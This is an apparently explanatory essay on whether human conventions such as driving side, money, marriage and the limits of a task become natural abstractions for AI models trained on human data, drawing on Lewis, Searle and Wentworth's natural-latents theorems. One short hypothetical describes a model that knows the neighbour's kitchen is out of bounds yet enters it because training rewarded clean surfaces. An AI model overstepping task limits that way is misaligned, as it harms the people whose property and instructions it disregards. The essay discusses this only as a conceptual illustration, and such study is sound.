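# Whether human conventions become natural abstractions for models trained on human data

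## What a convention is, what a natural abstraction is, and why the question matters

Suppose someone asks an assistant, human or machine, to clean the kitchen. Nearly everyone would agree that the request covers the worktops and the sink but not the neighbour's kitchen. They would agree less about the inside of the oven, and perhaps not at all about the out-of-date jars at the back of the cupboard. The job has limits because the people who ask for such things and the people who do them share a practice, and a somewhat different practice would have worked as well. The physics of the building doesn't set these limits. The grease on the hob continues into the extractor duct, the tiles run under the door into the hall, and the neighbour's kitchen has the same kind of crumbs.

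AI models learn mostly from text, pictures and records that people made, which are full of evidence of human conventions. Some researchers in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) think that most ordinary human concepts are ones nearly any capable learner would form, because they reflect the structure of the world itself. This claim is easier to defend for trees than for money, marriage or the point at which a cleaning job counts as done, which would disappear without the people who maintain them. If a model forms these concepts as people do, a short instruction can convey its limits without spelling them out, which matters a good deal for proposals to confine an AI system to its task. If the model forms close but different concepts, the difference may stay hidden until the model meets a case that training didn't cover.

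*Social Ontology* (Epstein 2018) traces the contrast between nature and convention to the Sophists of the fifth century BCE, who debated whether justice, law and language are rooted in nature (*phusis*) or in custom and law (*nomos*). Ancient writers developed little theory of how people create customs. In 1673 the legal theorist Samuel Pufendorf argued that conventions need no explicit agreement and that people may not even be aware of having them. David Hume then extended the idea to property, money, promises and government.

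### Conventions

The definition that most philosophers now start from, if only to disagree with it, is David Lewis's in *Convention* (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full. Lewis begins with coordination problems. Two people want to have dinner together and there are two restaurants. Neither cares which one they go to; each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. There are two equally good solutions, and neither person can bring one about alone. On Lewis's account a convention is a solution to a problem of this kind that keeps coming up. More exactly, a regularity *R* in how the members of a population behave in some recurrent situation is a convention when these conditions hold:

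1. All the members follow *R*.
2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same.
4. So long as at most one person departs from *R*, everyone prefers that nobody does.
5. There is another possible regularity, *R′*, which nobody could follow at the same time as *R*, and everyone would have the same preference about *R′* if at most one person departed from it.

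The conditions must also be common knowledge: everyone knows that they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up.

Driving on the right in the United States fits these conditions well. Drivers do it and expect it of each other, and they have much the same preferences, since nobody wants a head-on collision. A driver who sees everyone else on the right has good reason to drive there too, and wants any remaining drivers to do the same. Driving on the left would work equally well, as it does in Japan. The fifth condition requires such an alternative, which is what makes the practice arbitrary. Everyone also eats and sleeps, but we don't call these regularities conventions because they have no such alternative.

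Lewis relaxed his definition to allow occasional exceptions, but his critics have argued for larger changes. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional, so people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. Margaret Gilbert's example is a circle of friends who have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly any of them still do it. This convention consists mostly in what people think one *ought* to do. Records of the friends' behaviour would contain few notes, so anything that learns from such records would have to learn the "ought" from another source.

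Robert Sugden objects that Lewis's definition excludes conventions of property, which matter in the neighbour's kitchen. He considers two people who both want an item worth 2. If they share it, each gets 1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes everything. If both fight, the fight halves the item's value and each gets ½. One stable rule for people who face this situation repeatedly is "fight if you already have the thing, otherwise yield", which is more or less a convention of property. This rule fails Lewis's fourth condition because someone who holds on to her own things would rather others gave up theirs. Many of the limits on what an assistant may touch are limits of property, so a definition that excludes them is too narrow to be useful here.

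On a looser definition that covers all of these cases, a convention is a regularity of behaviour or classification that people keep up because others do, when a different one would also have worked. The definition includes classification to cover cases like the thank-you notes, which few people send even though the friends still classify not sending one as a lapse.

### Institutional facts

Some conventions create new facts as well as ordering what people already do. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) calls a fact *institutional* if it needs a human institution to exist, and *brute* if it does not. It is a brute fact that hydrogen atoms have one electron, and an institutional fact that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill or that Searle's sister got married on December 14. He argues that institutional facts rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For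 example, a bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

He contrasts such rules with those that regulate an existing activity. People could drive before anyone told them to keep right, but there was no chess before the rules of chess. Searle also distinguishes rules from conventions. In chess, it is a rule that checkmate wins and a convention that the king is taller than a pawn. In practice, most institutions combine the two because they involve an arbitrary choice somewhere, such as which paper to use as money or which words to say at a wedding.

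A banknote is money only because people accept that it has that status, and it would stop being money if everyone stopped regarding it as money. Its physics and chemistry are not enough, as Searle (2006) explains in *Social Ontology*, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape. The note's physical make-up hardly matters as long as it is easy to recognise, easy to carry and hard to forge.

Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective" to show that money can depend on minds and still be a matter of objective knowledge. A thing is subjective in its mode of existence if it depends on minds in order to exist, as pains and money do. A judgement is subjective if its truth depends on the attitudes of whoever makes it. "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is subjective in this sense, and "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632" is not. Money is subjective only in the first sense. Someone who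 takes a ten-dollar bill for a twenty is wrong, whatever he feels about it. A learner that studies people can therefore also be right or wrong about money.

Physical observation can miss the conventions that govern a scene. Searle describes a man who orders a beer in a Paris café, drinks it, leaves some money and goes. The waiter never owned the beer he handed over, the law requires the restaurant to post its prices, and the owner needs a licence from the French state. A chemical analysis of the café would reveal none of these facts.

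Searle also remarks that God, looking on from outside the world, would see no screwdrivers, only people who treat certain objects as screwdrivers. Those people's attitudes are real features of them, and in that sense are as much a part of the world as rocks. Much of the disagreement about AI models depends on how one reads this remark. A model might learn, in great detail, that people treat certain paper as money. It is not obvious whether the model then has the concept of money or only a theory about the people who have it.

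### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The idea of a natural abstraction comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. For Wentworth, an abstraction is a summary of some chunk of the world that keeps only the information relevant far away from that chunk. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he proposed that "most high-level abstract concepts used by humans" are natural, meaning that they match the way the physical world breaks up into parts. In his Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he writes that "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts".

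A box of gas is an example of his idea. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. A tiny error in one molecule's direction grows with every collision, so even an excellent guess about the starting positions very soon becomes worthless. The collisions don't change the number of molecules, their total energy or the volume of the box, and these three quantities are enough to calculate the pressure on the walls with the ideal gas law. An engineer who wants to know whether the lid will lift and a chemist who wants to know how much the gas will warm the next chamber need the same quantities for their different purposes, because almost nothing else about the gas makes a difference outside the box. "Far away" covers anything that the gas affects only through many noisy intermediate steps, whatever its distance in metres.

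The hypothesis makes three claims that could fail separately: most systems allow short summaries of this sort, these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought, and different kinds of learner arrive at them. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, something one might prove theorems about. In 2021 he wrote that the tools for testing any of them did not yet exist. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and present them in a standard form.

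Gas would obey the gas law in a universe without people. The side of the road cars drive on depends on people, but it still has the property Wentworth is looking for, because you can learn something about every car in Marseille from one car in Lyon. His claim is about "most" human concepts, so it could be true even if it held for trees and gases but not for money. The hypothesis therefore leaves open whether conventions are natural abstractions.

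A latent variable is a quantity that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. Suppose a person looks through street photographs from a country she has never visited. She can't see the rule that people drive on the left, but supposing it explains the positions of the cars, steering wheels and bus doors, and the direction of traffic at roundabouts. When researchers claim that a model has a concept, they usually mean that something inside the model plays this role. Wentworth and David Lorell later proposed two conditions, mediation and redundancy, for identifying the latent variables on which different learners should agree.

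### Some examples

The word "convention" covers many kinds of practice, and an argument that works for which side of the road to drive on may not work at all for marriage. The following cases differ mainly in how much nature constrains the choice.

| Example | What would have served instead | What nature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving side | The other side | Two cars cannot occupy the same space |
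| Banknotes | Other paper, coins, or cigarettes, as in prisoner-of-war camps | Money must be easy to carry and hard to forge |
| Marriage | Other ceremonies, age limits and rules on who may marry whom | Children need many years of care |
| The seven-day week | Ten days, as in revolutionary France | The Earth's rotation gives the day; a quarter of the moon's cycle is about 7.4 days |
| Base-ten numerals | Base sixty, as in Babylonia | Sums come out the same in any base; people have ten fingers |
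| A speed limit | A limit 10 km/h higher or lower | Braking distance grows with roughly the square of speed |
| The limits of a task | A practice in which cleaning a kitchen always includes the oven | Dirt spreads, and time runs out |

The last column shows why some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between what is conventional and what isn't. Cailin O'Connor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, measures how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. If having ten fingers did make base ten more likely to emerge, then base ten is less arbitrary by her measure than the side of the road people drive on.

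The examples also differ in how clear their boundaries are. There are two possible sides of the road to drive on, and everyone knows which one applies. A speed limit is an exact number on a sign, but many drivers exceed it slightly and many police officers let them, so the limit in practice is higher than the written one. Marriage has changed within living memory, and people who live under the same law disagree about what it is. The limits of a task are mostly unwritten, and people often notice them only when somebody oversteps them.

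### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a model "understands" money, or "gets" where a task ends, may be asking any of several things.

One question is whether the model represents the convention at all, meaning that something inside it tracks, for example, which side of the road people drive on, and affects its predictions. A model could caption street photographs fairly well by memorising towns, without any such representation.

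Two models may represent the same convention differently. One could hold a single driving-side variable for each country and work out the rest from it. The other could store separately which way the roundabouts turn, where the bus doors are and which side the steering wheel is on. Their predictions would be identical until a country switched sides, as Sweden did in 1967. The first model would then have to change one value, while the second would have to relearn each fact individually.

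A concept's *extension* is the set of cases it applies to. A model can agree with people about every kitchen that has come up so far and still disagree with them about the next one. Suppose two neighbours knock through the wall between their kitchens and end up with one long room and two sinks. People might well disagree about whether "clean the kitchen" now includes the far end. Since there may be no single correct answer, it makes sense to ask whether the model extends the concept *acceptably*, in a way that those who keep up the convention would go along with.

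A model can recognise a convention without following it, just as a burglar knows the house belongs to someone else. It might classify the neighbour's kitchen as out of bounds, give good reasons if asked, and still go in because its training rewarded spotless surfaces.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a concept off a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it, whether another model would organise it the same way, what happens in the room with two sinks, or whether the model will stay on its own side of the wall.

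### Three views

The most optimistic view is that conventions leave such strong regularities in any world with people in it that every capable learner there would discover them, just as it would discover the gas law. A second view is that conventional concepts depend on the needs and inner workings of the beings who use them, so a different kind of mind has no reason to draw the same distinctions. A third view is that a model trained on human data does learn something stable, but it learns how people tend to judge, which can differ from what their own rules require.

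## The view that any learner in a world with people would recover their conventions

Conventions are arbitrary, which makes them look like poor candidates for natural abstractions. Defenders of the optimistic view reply that a practice can be arbitrary and still be among the most useful things to know about a place. A pedestrian in London needs to know that cars drive on the left, and it makes no difference to her that the right would have served as well. The argument draws mostly on Wentworth's work and on discussions of it, and it has three premises:

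1. Conventions shape what people do, and what they build, in many places and over long periods.
2. A learner that predicts a world with people well must keep track of whatever shapes behaviour that widely.
3. Learners have limited memory and computing power, so they compress what they track into short summaries, and different learners arrive at the same ones.

If these are true, a capable learner in a world with people will form summaries that match human conventions, even if it has no use for them. The claim about shared summaries is the hardest to establish. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove some theorems relevant to it in *Natural Latents*.

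### How an arbitrary practice becomes natural

In the discussion under Wentworth's 2021 proposal, one commenter doubted that justice could be a natural abstraction in the way that trees might be. The commenter argued that human ideas of justice depend on our social instincts, which are complicated products of a long and chaotic evolutionary history, so it would be surprising if they matched one of a few natural options. But the commenter also suggested that such a concept could become natural if sufficiently influential agents used it. It would then be important for predicting things far away, which is what Wentworth means by natural.

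Wentworth agreed and added that the same thing can happen without agents. If the Earth were destroyed and a single tree survived, most of that tree's DNA sequence would not help predict anything far from the tree. In reality, many genetically similar trees exist, so the sequence is informative about all of them and could count as a natural abstraction.

Much of a tree's DNA is a historical accident, and a somewhat different sequence would have grown much the same tree. The actual sequence is worth knowing because there are so many copies of it. Conventions also become important through repetition. If two friends agree that a red scarf means "let's leave this party", hardly anything outside their friendship depends on it. When a whole country treats a red light as an instruction to stop, the practice affects where brake pads wear out, how long deliveries take and which junctions have accidents.

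On this account, a convention can be more or less natural, can stop being natural when people give it up, and can be natural in only one place. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asks about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answers that the episode is a natural abstraction within the cone of air that carries the signal, just as a gear's rotation speed is within the gear. Similarly, the British driving side can be a natural abstraction in Britain even though it doesn't help predict traffic in Calais.

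Wentworth also describes a result he calls the telephone theorem, which applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours and influence anything else through a chain of intermediate steps. Over a long chain, noise wipes out nearly everything, leaving only the information that each step conserves almost perfectly. In a gas, the laws of physics conserve the total energy. People conserve a convention by correcting each other, as when drivers sound their horns at a car on the wrong side of the road or a cashier hands back a foreign coin. This correction is imperfect, so a convention usually lasts only for a certain time and over a certain area. Pronunciation, for example, drifts over a few generations even though parents correct their children.

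A learner does not need to know every detail of an abstraction to use it. Wentworth points out that no one can keep a tree's full DNA sequence in mind, but people can refer to it, reason about it and work out how to measure it. Similarly, most people know that company law determines who owes what when a firm goes bankrupt, and they can find out what the rules are, though few could recite them. A model might likewise represent an institution mainly as something that explains a lot of behaviour, and fill in the details as it gets more data.

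### What it takes to predict people

Suppose a learner's only job is to forecast a country's hourly electricity demand. Temperature and daylight account for much of the variation, but they don't explain why demand falls every Saturday and Sunday. If the learner used the nearest astronomical cycle, a quarter of the moon's, it would be off by half a week after nine weeks and would predict the weekend drop in midweek. To forecast well, it has to find a cycle of exactly seven days, which no physical process outside human society follows.

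This learner recovers only a small part of the convention of the seven-day week. It learns nothing about sabbaths or payslips, or about which day people call Tuesday. It would have needed much more of the convention if it also had to predict timetables, diaries and employment contracts. How much of a practice a learner recovers depends on what it has to predict, and a model trained on human text has to predict almost everything people use the week for.

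On Lewis's account, conventions consist largely of people's expectations and preferences, which are harder to observe than electricity demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, objects that an AI is unlikely to share concepts whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them. In a 2024 discussion of this objection, another participant replied that predictions also depend on human internals when their subject is closely tied to human behaviour, as house prices and election results are. A predictor could in principle simulate everyone's nerve cells, but treating people as agents who act on what they want takes far less computation. The participant therefore expected an efficient model of anything closely tied to people to contain fairly explicit variables for what those people value.

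Someone then pointed out that what people say they value often differs from what they pursue. The reply was that a good predictor would have variables for both. People use their professed values to understand themselves, and this self-image affects what they do, even when they don't live up to it. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps predict the mistakes students will make.

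This point is useful for conventions because people follow so many of them imperfectly. In a town with a limit of 50 km/h, most cars might travel between 45 and 58 km/h. The limit helps explain this range, and it also explains why drivers brake near a camera and why someone caught at 70 makes excuses. Gilbert's friends, with their unwritten thank-you notes, are a more extreme case. A learner that saw their text messages might have to explain why they keep apologising for notes they haven't sent, and the simplest explanation is that they think they should have sent them.

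The participant who made the coupling argument applied it only to what a model represents, and saw no particular reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it had represented. Wentworth has taken a similar position on the concept "easy to understand". He thinks it might be a natural concept for any mind that needs to predict humans, though he isn't confident of this. He wouldn't expect an AI to use the concept in its own thinking the way a person does.

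The argument also doesn't establish whether a learner stores what it knows as a single variable for driving side or as many separate facts. To conclude that different learners share the concept, the optimist has to show that something common underlies these different ways of storing the same information.

### Natural latents

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized a general version of this problem, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the traffic in two cities, or in one city in March and in June. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each explains them with their own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be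 certain that, whatever latent Bob uses, hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

The answer uses two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything that the observations have in common, so that someone who knows Λ gets no further help from *X*₁ in predicting *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

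Early rolls of a loaded die, for example, help predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the loading. Once you know the loading, the early rolls don't improve your predictions, so the loading is a mediator between the rolls.

A latent satisfies *redundancy* if you can work it out from any single observation. For two observations, this means Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because you can tell the colour from any patch.

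A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. You can measure the temperature in either chunk, and once you know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in the other.

The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′ over the same observations. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) both equal Λ′. Mediation means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

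Alice can get her guarantee by using a natural latent. Her latent is then redundant, and Bob's is a mediator by assumption, so his determines hers. No condition weaker than redundancy would be enough, because Bob's latent might be *X*₁, a complete record of the first city, or it might be *X*₂. Either one is a mediator, since it trivially accounts for everything the two share. Alice's latent has to be recoverable in both cases, so each observation alone must determine it, which is what redundancy requires. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in how they label the same values.

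Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is an upper limit on the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of the observations. In this approximate version of the theorem, someone who knows Λ has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The redundancy error is doubled because it applies once for each observation.

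The theorem doesn't depend on what produced the regularity, so it applies to traffic rules as well as temperature, provided they meet its quantitative conditions.

### The driving side

Suppose that a country has a rule about which side to drive on, and that a learner starts out thinking left and right equally likely. Each driver keeps to the rule 95% of the time, independently of the others. The rule then mediates exactly, because once you know it, the position of one car tells you nothing more about the position of another. Redundancy holds only approximately. After seeing a single car on the left, the learner is 95% sure that the rule is left, and its remaining uncertainty is

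−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits,

out of the 1 bit it started with.

Three cars are much better evidence than one. About 86% of the time all three are on the same side, and the odds are then 6,859 to 1 that this is the correct side. The rest of the time they split two to one. Two cars on opposite sides then cancel out, and the learner knows only as much as it would from seeing the third car alone. On average, three cars leave about 0.043 bits of uncertainty.

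The next table shows the effect of grouping cars into batches. *X*₁ is a batch of cars in one city, and *X*₂ is a batch of the same size in another. The last column applies the theorem to a second learner whose latent mediates exactly.

| Cars in each batch | Uncertainty about the rule after seeing one batch | Most uncertainty that can remain for someone who knows the second learner's latent |
|---|---|---|
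| 1 | 0.286 bits | 0.573 bits |
| 3 | 0.043 bits | 0.085 bits |
| 5 | 0.007 bits | 0.014 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping. Their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so it is usually better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each.

The second learner may have nothing in its model that looks like a driving side. Perhaps it keeps a long list of where bus doors are and which way roundabouts turn. If the list explains everything that traffic in the two cities has in common, the driving side can be worked out from it almost perfectly. This is the best support for the optimistic view, because it covers learners that organise their knowledge in ways nobody anticipated.

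The example assumes that drivers break the rule independently of each other, but roadworks can send a whole street onto the wrong side for a week. Two cars at the same roadworks share information that the national rule doesn't explain, so mediation fails for them. Taking the batches from different cities is safer, which is one reason to picture *X*₁ and *X*₂ as far apart.

They can also be far apart in time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system in which, after *T* steps, one component has almost certainly stayed the same and everything else has changed so many times that its starting state no longer matters. The conserved component should then be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. Over a month in Stockholm in 1966, every car moved many times and the driving side stayed the same. The driving side changed between 1966 and 1968, so it would not have met this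 condition over that longer period.

A different problem arises when the observations cover many conventions at once. Two French cities share a currency, a language and a public holiday on 14 July as well as a driving side. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are full records of life in the two cities, the driving side alone does not explain everything they have in common. A natural latent over the full records, if there is one, has to include all these things. The driving side is still redundant, so any mediator still determines it, but a learner could represent it as one part of a large bundle called "France". The driving side is a natural latent by itself only over narrower observations, such as the positions of cars. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

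### A disputed marriage

The people in the driving example all share the same rule, even if they sometimes break it, but people can apply different rules to marriage. A couple might divorce in a civil court after eleven years of marriage and then obtain an annulment from the Catholic Church. Under civil law they were married until the divorce, but under the Church's rule they never were, because an annulment is a finding that there was never a valid marriage.

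Suppose half the communities in a country follow the civil rule, half follow the religious one, and members of the same community always agree. If we ask two members of a randomly chosen community about the couple, they are equally likely to both say yes or both say no. Their answers therefore share 1 bit of information.

A single national concept of marriage, on which the couple have the same status everywhere, doesn't help a learner predict whether a particular community will answer yes or no. Given that concept, the two answers still share one full bit of information, so the mediation error is 1. Given the community's rule, both answers are certain, so they share no further information, and either answer alone identifies the rule. Both errors are therefore zero, which makes the community's rule the natural latent.

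In practice a learner would see mostly ordinary couples, for whom the two rules give the same verdict. If one couple in twenty is disputed, a single verdict from a community, together with the facts about the couple, leaves an average of 0.95 bits of uncertainty about which rule the community follows. After verdicts on 50 different couples, there is about an 8% chance that none of them was disputed, and the average uncertainty falls to 0.077 bits. A learner with plenty of data from each community could therefore recover the rules even though disputes are rare.

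Different learners can converge on a convention only if there is some agreement within communities, so it matters that the disagreement here is between them. If everyone chose a rule by privately tossing a coin, two neighbours' answers would share no information, and the only natural latent behind them would be a trivial one that never varies. If nine people in ten followed their own community's rule and the rest followed the other, two answers from the same community would share about 0.32 bits of information.

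On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth described an informal test for words that lack a natural abstraction. People who use such a word get confused whenever they try to talk to each other, because nobody has quite the same concept. "Married" mostly passes this test. A priest and a registrar may disagree about whether a couple is married, but each understands the rule the other is using, and they can clear the matter up by adding "in civil law" or "in the eyes of the Church". "A fair share of the housework" does less well, since two people can argue about it for years without finding out whether they disagree about the housework or about fairness. The test is limited as evidence about AI because it only shows whether people share a concept, and they might share it because they have similar brains.

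### What the theorems leave open

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations at hand and on how to divide them into *X*₁ and *X*₂. They can disagree about everything else. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of wedding or vehicle outside those observations, so two learners whose latents match perfectly on existing cases may still disagree on new ones.

The theorems are also about information, which a system can contain in a form that is hard to extract. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt all its outputs, and it would perform optimally although its internal states looked like noise. Optimal performance alone is therefore not enough to produce recognisable concepts. Wentworth expects the additional structure to come from how evolution and training select solutions. Both tend to favour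 solutions that still work after small changes to the system's parameters or to the data, and he thinks these are much more likely to use natural abstractions.

Wentworth and Lorell give two further reasons to expect different learners to converge, both of which follow from the central theorem. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning every other mediator contains at least as much information. So a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to send the natural latent through it. The natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must keep working when some inputs are faulty should tend to rely on it. They present both as intuitive expectations and say that convergence was not the paper's main focus.

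The argument from narrow channels is weaker for conventions than it looks. The driving sides of 200 countries come to 200 bits at most, and a model with billions of parameters could store each bit a hundred times, separately for bus doors, roundabouts and so on, while using little of its capacity. The pressure to compress is stronger for contract law, where a few principles account for many separate facts. It is also stronger when data are scarce. A learner that has seen only a few photographs of a country will make better guesses about which way traffic goes around its roundabouts if it has already connected that direction with the side the steering wheel is on.

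The theorems support only part of the premise about shared summaries. They show that a redundant convention can be recovered from any model that explains the relevant observations. The optimist's further claim that the model will treat the convention as a single thing is speculative and relies on expectations about training.

### Conventions that could have been set anywhere

A road has only two sides, so a learner with a roughly accurate idea of where people drive can identify the convention exactly. Many conventions have alternatives that are much closer together. The age of majority, at which the law begins to treat someone as an adult, could be 18, 19, or 18 years and five weeks. England lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970, and Japan lowered it from 20 to 18 in 2022.

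Such cases are hard to reconcile with one of Wentworth's claims. In the 2021 discussions he said that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another. A tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, and other people may distinguish several kinds. But he argued that two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. If he is right, indicating a concept roughly is enough to identify it exactly, and specifying which concepts humans use doesn't require a detailed account of human values.

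Wentworth's main evidence is how quickly children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Wentworth told AXRP that there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, and that finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must therefore start with a much shorter list of possible meanings. Natural abstractions would supply such a list, but an inborn human list would explain the baby's speed just as well.

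A country could set its age of majority at any point in a continuous range of several years, and neighbouring choices would work almost equally well. A defender of Wentworth's claim can answer that a learner only has to find the convention in force, not choose among the possible ones. In most countries the statute book, newspapers and official forms all give the same whole number, so a model trained on text would have no trouble finding it.

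A learner that saw only how officials treated people would find it harder. Suppose it has 100 cases, with ages spread evenly between 13 and 23, and knows in each case whether the person counted as an adult. The oldest person who didn't count and the youngest who did will typically be about ten weeks apart in age, and the threshold could be anywhere in that gap. Another learner with a different 100 cases would have a different gap, so the two might settle on thresholds a few weeks apart. Discreteness is supposed to rule out such close but different concepts.

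In the language of natural latents, the exact threshold fails redundancy because neither set of cases determines it. A coarser version can still pass. Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case, in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is unknown, with all values equally likely. Each batch lets her estimate the bias only to within about 0.03, so her two estimates will differ slightly, but both batches nearly always give the same answer about whether heads or tails is more common. Knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other, almost all of it from coins close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knew the true bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

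Rounding an age to the nearest year has the same effect. Both learners would say 18, and would be unlikely to disagree unless the true threshold were close to halfway between two birthdays, which is rare because legislators almost always choose a birthday. The discreteness comes from legislators' preference for numbers that are easy to remember and check, and a learner that expects people to choose round numbers can use it. Wentworth's conclusion then holds for the age of majority, though for a different reason than for snow.

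Wentworth's other answer to cases like this is that formal definitions are proxies for the concepts behind them, and that people are bad at writing such definitions. In the AXRP interview he compares a concept to a cluster of similar things. One can describe a typical fish and the main ways fish vary without drawing a sharp line around them. A whale is at the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals, but this does not make "fish" a bad concept. By the same reasoning, "grown-up" would be the natural concept, and the age of 18 would be a rough legal proxy for it.

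This view is plausible for growing up, which is gradual and happens everywhere, but it doesn't work for institutional facts such as being old enough to vote. Where the voting age is 18, someone who turns 18 tomorrow can't vote in an election today, however mature she is. A learner that had only the cluster of grown-ups would get her case wrong, because predicting who gets a ballot paper requires knowing the exact age. That cutoff is part of the rule people accept, and they often chose one because the cluster had no clear edge.

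The discreteness claim is hardest to defend for conventions that have neither a natural cluster nor a round number. In many places, people have an understanding about how late a guest may arrive for dinner, or how far over the speed limit a driver can go before the police stop them. Longtime residents would give slightly different answers, and so would learners trained on different records of what those residents do. They could all agree that ten minutes late is fine and two hours is rude, but they would start to disagree at around forty minutes. More data would not necessarily settle the learners' disagreement, since the people they learned from disagree too.

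## The view that conventional concepts stay tied to the beings who use them

A landlord, an insurer and a priest may all ask whether two people are a couple, but for different reasons. The landlord wants to know if they will go on sharing the flat and paying the rent, the insurer who gets the pension when one of them dies, and the priest whether the Church recognises their wedding. Even these three people from the same town would sort the same couples differently. Sceptics about natural abstractions suspect that a mind with no home, pension or religion would have no reason to sort couples in any of these ways.

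### Four conditions for sharing a concept

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) argues that two systems arrive at the same concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike. He imagines pairs of systems that end up with different concepts and asks whether each pair would refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. In each case, he expects a defender to explain the mismatch by pointing to some difference between the two systems. The hypothesis should then have included similarity in that respect as a condition.

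Suppose two systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first forms a concept of blue. A defender of natural abstractions would attribute this difference to the cameras, so two systems need similar senses to form the same concepts. They also need similar environments. Someone from North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid outsiders, has no concept of a laptop because he has never come across one. Similar physical constraints are needed too, because a tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would still lack the brain to form a concept of Bulgaria.

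Harwood uses a game to show how constraints and goals shape concepts. The board has 6 by 6 squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player gets one point for every black square in the top half and one for every white square in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

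Two different programs can play perfectly. One has a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares, and the other has one instruction for the top half and one for the bottom half. Only the second uses the concept "top half", and training would favour it only if there were some penalty for long programs.

Suppose that two systems, A and B, both have to use short programs. A is scored as above, while B gets points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle 4 by 4. Harwood expects A to divide the board into top and bottom, and B to divide it into rim and middle. Knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim, because each half has 10 rim squares out of 18.

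A real example is the dance honeybees use to tell other bees where to find nectar. People normally have no concept of it because they have no use for it. They can learn what the dance means, but Harwood argues that this is hardly what "naturally converge" suggests, because it took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. If the hypothesis requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, he thinks it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts. He reports that another researcher, Alex Altair, suggested a less trivial possibility, that small changes in a system's goals change its concepts only slightly and it takes enormously different goals to change them a lot. Harwood knew of no work that had tested this.

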